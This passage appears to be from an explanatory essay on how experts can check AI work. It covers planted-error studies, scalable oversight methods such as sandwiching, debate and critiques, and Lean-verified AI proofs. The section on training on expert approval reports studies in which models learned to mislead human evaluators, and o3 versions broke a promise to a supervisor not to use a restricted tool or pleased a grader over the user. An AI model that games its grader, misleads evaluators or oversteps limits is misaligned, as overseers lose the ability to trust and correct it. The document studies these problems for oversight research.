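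Researchers can identify these pairs only if the experts judge each answer's correctness separately from their preference, as First Proof's referees did when they scored correctness apart from exposition. Even then, the verdicts don't show how accurate either system is. If experts flag 3% of a system's answers as wrong, they may have caught every error of a system that is wrong 3% of the time, or 30% of the errors of one that is wrong 10% of the time. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to measure how many errors the experts miss.

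### Planting errors

One way to measure how well experts can check an AI's work is to insert known errors and count how many the experts find. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI judge for teaching videos, inserted errors into the judge's verdicts. The experts who checked the verdicts caught 44% of the inserted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct verdicts.

False alarms matter more as systems improve. If experts had these rates when judging scientific answers, they would flag 13.4% of the answers from a system that was wrong 10% of the time, and two thirds of those flags would be false alarms. They would flag 16.8% of the answers from a system that was wrong twice as often. If the catch rate and the false alarm rate are known, researchers can work back to the true figure:

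true error rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate).

For the better system this gives (13.4 − 10) / (44 − 10) = 10%. Dividing by 0.34 makes the margin of error about three times as wide, so the correction needs a large study.

Experts may also notice an error without acting on it. In the *EduPanel* study, experts changed their own ratings in 21% of cases when the AI's verdict contained a planted error, and in 17% when it was correct. Their final ratings would have shown little about what they had noticed, so this is another reason to record verdicts separately.

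Good planted errors are hard to make. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first set was too easy, so Litvak made subtler ones, partly by deleting information whose absence a careful reader would notice. The best reviewer, GPT-5.5, found 71 errors, and the weakest tool found 30. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions.

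GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and Litvak did not measure how many were false alarms. Another AI decided which comments matched a planted error, with only spot checks by hand. It is unclear whether the planted errors resemble those that psychologists make. Litvak suggests estimating how common each type of error is by dividing the number found by the catch rate, but points out that this fails for errors that no system can catch.

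In a preference study, experts may also catch one system's errors more easily than another's. Suppose 10% of A's answers and 20% of B's contain an error, but experts catch 30% of A's errors and only 15% of B's because B's prose is more convincing. They will flag 3% of the answers from each system, and the two will look equally accurate. Researchers should therefore plant errors in each system's answers, written in that system's style, and calculate a separate catch rate for each.

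Researchers can also estimate the catch rate from real errors by having two experts check the same answers independently. If the first expert finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, with 4 in common, then the first caught 4 of the second's 10, a catch rate of about 40%. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 4 = 30 errors, of which the two found 18. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. The method assumes that the experts don't share blind spots, but they probably do, so the true total is probably higher.

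### Training on expert approval

In the model above, the systems don't respond to what experts miss, but systems trained on expert approval do. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that the errors left after such training are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

Suppose a system makes 20 errors in 100 answers, ten obvious and ten subtle. Experts catch 80% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, or nine in total, and training removes those nine. Two obvious errors and nine subtle ones remain, and the same experts now catch only 2.5 of them on average. By their count, errors have fallen by 72%, but the real fall is 45%. The catch rate has also dropped from 45% to 23%, so researchers who measured it by planting errors before the training would have to measure it again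 afterwards.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model to produce answers that people rate highly, can also make wrong answers more persuasive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), models trained on an imperfect approval signal learned to persuade evaluators even when the answers were wrong. Models rewarded for true correctness gave more correct answers, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On question-answering tasks, these models' explanations were generally unconvincing, so evaluators often said they were unsure. A preference study might have missed most of the improvement in correctness.

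More recent work suggests that a model can learn to follow its grader in general, not just pick up particular tricks. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested several versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents said that the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other's said the reverse.

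In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could not finish the task without it. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewards honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40% and 24%, so the effect of the grader description grew from 16 percentage points to 78. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account, gives a simpler example in which a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data described a grader that rewards even ones, and the model answered 4.

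These versions of o3 had no safety training, and their grader was a program rather than a panel of experts. But if experts' ratings supplied the reward, the experts would be the grader. Højmark and colleagues warn that with a flawed grader, such a model pursues what looks correct over what is correct. In a preference study, it would do well both on questions that the experts can check and on questions that they can't.

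Scientists' preferences are also becoming easier to learn. For *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026), Fan, Wang and colleagues asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to each compare 15 pairs of research proposals. Their system then predicted each researcher's choices on ten more pairs. It scored 0.69 on a measure that gives more weight to confident choices and counts a prediction as correct only if it stays the same when the order of the proposals is reversed. GPT-5.5, given the same 15 comparisons in its prompt, scored 0.48. Two of the researchers made opposite choices on some of the same pairs, and the system correctly predicted some of these differences.

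Most of that success came from a general model of what researchers prefer, which scored 0.68 without any information about the individuals. Learning their personal tastes added about 0.01, or roughly one of the 70 test pairs.

The system describes proposals by six qualities: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. It does not include whether a proposal's claims are true. Fan and colleagues improved the scoring using evidence that emerged after the proposals, for example by requiring more support for claims of novelty. This should make the scores harder to inflate, but the system still predicts what a researcher will like. If a developer used it as a reward, an assistant could learn to tailor its proposals to appeal to each reader, whether or not the ideas would work.

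*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses citations instead of individual choices. The paper trains one model to predict which of two papers has more citations for its age and field, or a similar relative measure, then uses that model's judgements to train another to propose ideas. Citations come from many scientists over a long time, so a paper is less likely to earn them through good writing alone. But they measure a community's attention, which a mistaken paper can attract too.

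### Sandwiching

Researchers have proposed several ways to help people supervise systems that know more than they do, an aim they call *scalable oversight*. These methods are hard to test on a superhuman assistant because nobody can be certain whether the supervisors reached the right answer.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, proposed a way around this in 2021, called *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than non-experts but experts can still judge the result. The non-experts supervise the model using the method being tested, and experts then judge the results to assess how well the non-experts did. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the measure of success as the gap between what non-experts and experts achieve as supervisors. The experts judge results as they would in a preference study, but their judgements test the supervision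 method as well as the model.

The best-known early result was encouraging. Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who answered difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable language model did better than either the model alone or people working without it.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found a less encouraging explanation. On factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Some of them may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest.

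A person who answers the questions they know and copies a model on the rest can be more accurate than either alone, without anyone detecting an error. Suppose the person knows the answer to 20% of questions, and the model is right 75% of the time, both on the remaining questions and overall. The person will be right 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 80% of the time, five points more than the model. If the model is right 95% of the time, the person will be right 96% of the time, and the advantage shrinks to one point.

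Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. An AI model's initial answer was right for exactly three of the four. People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting its initial answer. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which did not reliably improve their overall accuracy but did help when the model was wrong. In a further experiment, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

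### Debate

In *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge decides between them. Each system is meant to expose faults in the other's case that the judge would otherwise miss. Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested how debate and a single adviser affected judges' accuracy on claims about COVID-19. After a debate, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Among judges who began with mainstream views, a single adviser reduced accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%.

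A larger study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), collected 507 human judgements in five experiments. It covered ten technical subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.028). With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

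The evidence for debate is weaker than the 16-point gain suggests. There were two possible answers, so judges who began at 41.3% would have improved to about 50% just by guessing. The percentages are consistent with 92 judges, and with so few, a final accuracy of 57.6% is not reliably better than chance. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase was not significant (p = 1.0). Groups did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% when several people judged the same debate and cast weighted votes.

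Debate did not reliably help AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop could be due to chance. In groups of the same AI model, a judge that was the only one with the right answer gave it up more often than a judge that was the only one with the wrong answer corrected it. A laboratory that replaced its human judges with cheaper AI ones would therefore need to test the AI judges separately.

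Other work that Carro and colleagues review also has mixed results. Debate helps most when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. Training with debate can make debaters more accurate, but it may also teach them to exploit the judge's weaknesses. One 2026 study found that training with debate led to less cheating for reward than a standard method based on AI feedback.

### Critiques and smaller tasks

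A simpler form of help is a list of possible errors written by another AI, which can include problems that people overlook. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, one scientist agreed with an AI reviewer about a major problem that none of the human reviewers had mentioned. Another thought the AI reviews were very good on technical matters, but that the human reviewers made points that can only come from years of experience.

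If critiques raised the experts' catch rate from 30% to 70% in the model of systems A and B, the experts would flag exactly one answer in 19 of 100 pairs instead of 9. That would make it much easier to compare correctness. But they would still prefer A in only 37% of all pairs, so even with good critiques, overall preference doesn't measure accuracy.

A shared critique can also make experts agree for the wrong reason. In a small test in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper using the same AI-written critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A test on one paper can't show which ratings were better, but the critique may have narrowed the range by drawing everyone's attention to the same points. Researchers can check for this by asking experts for a verdict both before and after they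 read the critique. They can also plant false objections in the critiques and see how many experts accept them.

Another approach is to split a large task into parts that people can check, which helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) applies this approach to tasks that need more knowledge than any one expert has. Its method uses *complementary labels*, which mark an answer as wrong without identifying the right one. For example, a cardiologist might be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient has.

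Such partial knowledge is enough to estimate a system's accuracy. Suppose each question has five possible answers, and an expert rules out one of the four wrong ones at random. When the system answers wrongly, it will have chosen the ruled-out answer a quarter of the time. If the system chooses a ruled-out answer in 5% of all cases, its error rate is about 4 × 5% = 20%. With 400 cases, the margin of error is about 8.5 percentage points, compared with 4 points if experts could identify the right answers. The estimate also depends on the ruled-out answers being random, which is unlikely if experts mostly rule out the easy ones.

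Bowkis and colleagues see two further difficulties with splitting up work. Some parts will still require judgement, such as deciding how relevant an experiment is to the conclusion. The parts can also share a mistake that nobody sees when checking them one at a time. In their example, ten studies all suggest that a new AI system is safe. Suppose each would miss a danger 10% of the time. If the studies were independent, the chance that all ten missed it would be one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and would all miss the danger if it is, the chance is at least 5%.

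None of these methods seems to be in regular use for supervising the most advanced systems. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) say they know of no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production. They also expect the volume of AI work to overwhelm reviewers long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

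### A test case in mathematics

Unlike most scientists, mathematicians can address this problem with proof checkers for formal languages such as Lean. Within its limits, such a checker catches every error and raises no false alarms, no matter how far the proof exceeds its readers' abilities. The largest test of this method so far took place in October and November 2026.

On October 6, OpenAI released AI-written papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (2026), by Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, reports that the papers fully solved 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. About 42% of the results, or roughly 156, came with complete proofs in Lean, though Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

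Mathematicians have to check the 200 or so results without a complete Lean proof by reading them, and some of the papers depend on one another. The proof that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions runs to 62 pages and uses two other new results from the same release, so a referee who approves it is relying on three papers. In First Proof, 30 referees needed two days to grade 39 solutions, so checking hundreds of longer papers this way would take a great deal of expert time.

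The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, was far too long to referee. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day.

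The computer checks took about a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof met four conditions:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully checked the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
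- Several separate checkers accepted the proof, including two that come with formal proofs of their own reliability.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, independently compiled all 175,187 files and ran another checker on the 1.5 million declarations that the main theorems use. In October, OpenAI's model had proved that the zeta function, whose zeros the hypothesis describes, has no zeros in part of the region where they might have been. The full hypothesis implies this, so mathematicians now have a separate proof of the October theorem.

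### What mathematicians still have to judge

Only one of the four conditions, the check of the formal statement, depends on expert judgement, but the others are useless without it. For example, Harald Helfgott proved that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. If someone accidentally wrote "some" instead of "every" in the formal version, the checker would accept 7 = 2 + 2 + 3 as a complete proof.

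The risk varies by theorem. The formal statement of OpenAI's result on the zeta function is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's standard definition, so an expert can check it quickly. A statement about newer or more complicated objects may need many new definitions, and a mistake in any of them could change its meaning. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking that they match is still far less work than checking the proofs, and experts are well qualified to make this judgment of correctness.

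Judges also have to assess a result's importance. Leech and colleagues report that the release solved 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, but AI systems had compiled that list. They rate significance separately from originality, calling the theorem about the zeta function unprecedented in significance but quoting a verdict of "nothing much" on its originality. The number theorist Frank Calegari was more impressed and called it a very strong intermediate result that nobody had expected anyone to prove without the full hypothesis. Mathematicians can disagree about the theorem's importance even though they know it is true.

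A checker also can't settle credit, which First Proof scores separately. When a proof has 17 million lines of code and no paper, even finding out whose ideas it uses is a research project. Rubinstein has begun by listing the published results that the Riemann proof relies on.

Understanding the proof takes the longest. Two days after it came out, Rubinstein posted a 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the central argument to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms but proves none of them outright, so a reader still has to rely on the Lean code for that part. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist whom Torres cites, expects that extracting the ideas will take years. Computer checking can also add certainty without adding insight. In September, AI agents produced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had already proved. Kevin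 Buzzard, who led a human project to do the same, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a direct test of understanding, in which independent auditors question the people responsible for AI-written research. Those people have to explain the research without AI help, much as students defend a thesis. If they can't, work that depends on it stops until they can. The proposal is for AI companies, where a misunderstood change could make a system unsafe. Mathematicians can take more time to work out why a theorem is true, because it stays true in the meantime.

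Experts' preferences become informative once a computer has checked both proofs, as with First Proof's correct solutions. In the model of A and B, the 70% preference for B's writing would then be a sound result about writing, because nobody could mistake it for a judgment of correctness.

### Sciences without a proof checker

In most sciences, something other than a computer has to reveal the errors, and it often takes much longer.

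| Field | What can reveal an error | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A proof checker, if the formal statement is right | Hours or days |
| Rainfall forecasting | Radar | Minutes or hours |
| Radiology | Later scans, biopsies or surgery, for some patients | Days to years |
| Ideas for AI research | Experiments | Around 100 hours of work in the Stanford study |
| Psychology | Repeating the study | Months or years |
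| Safety of a new AI system | Indirect tests, then its behaviour in use | Possibly after it has caused harm |

When a reliable result will come soon, scientists need expert opinion only until it arrives. Bowkis and colleagues point out that science as a whole has often recovered from poor judgement this way. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether, until Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory led them to abandon the idea. Correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to test with confidence. It may come too late for AI safety, because people could release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error in the research used to judge it safe.

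Computers can still check parts of the work in these fields, such as calculations, code and whether a cited source exists. Checking the rest depends on what the researchers chose to report. Unlike a formal proof, which a checker rejects if a necessary step is missing, a psychology paper can leave out a great deal and still read well. Litvak deleted the details of preregistration (a public plan made before the study) from one of the papers in the planted-error test, along with the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published only the one that worked. None of the AI reviewers mentioned that anything was missing.
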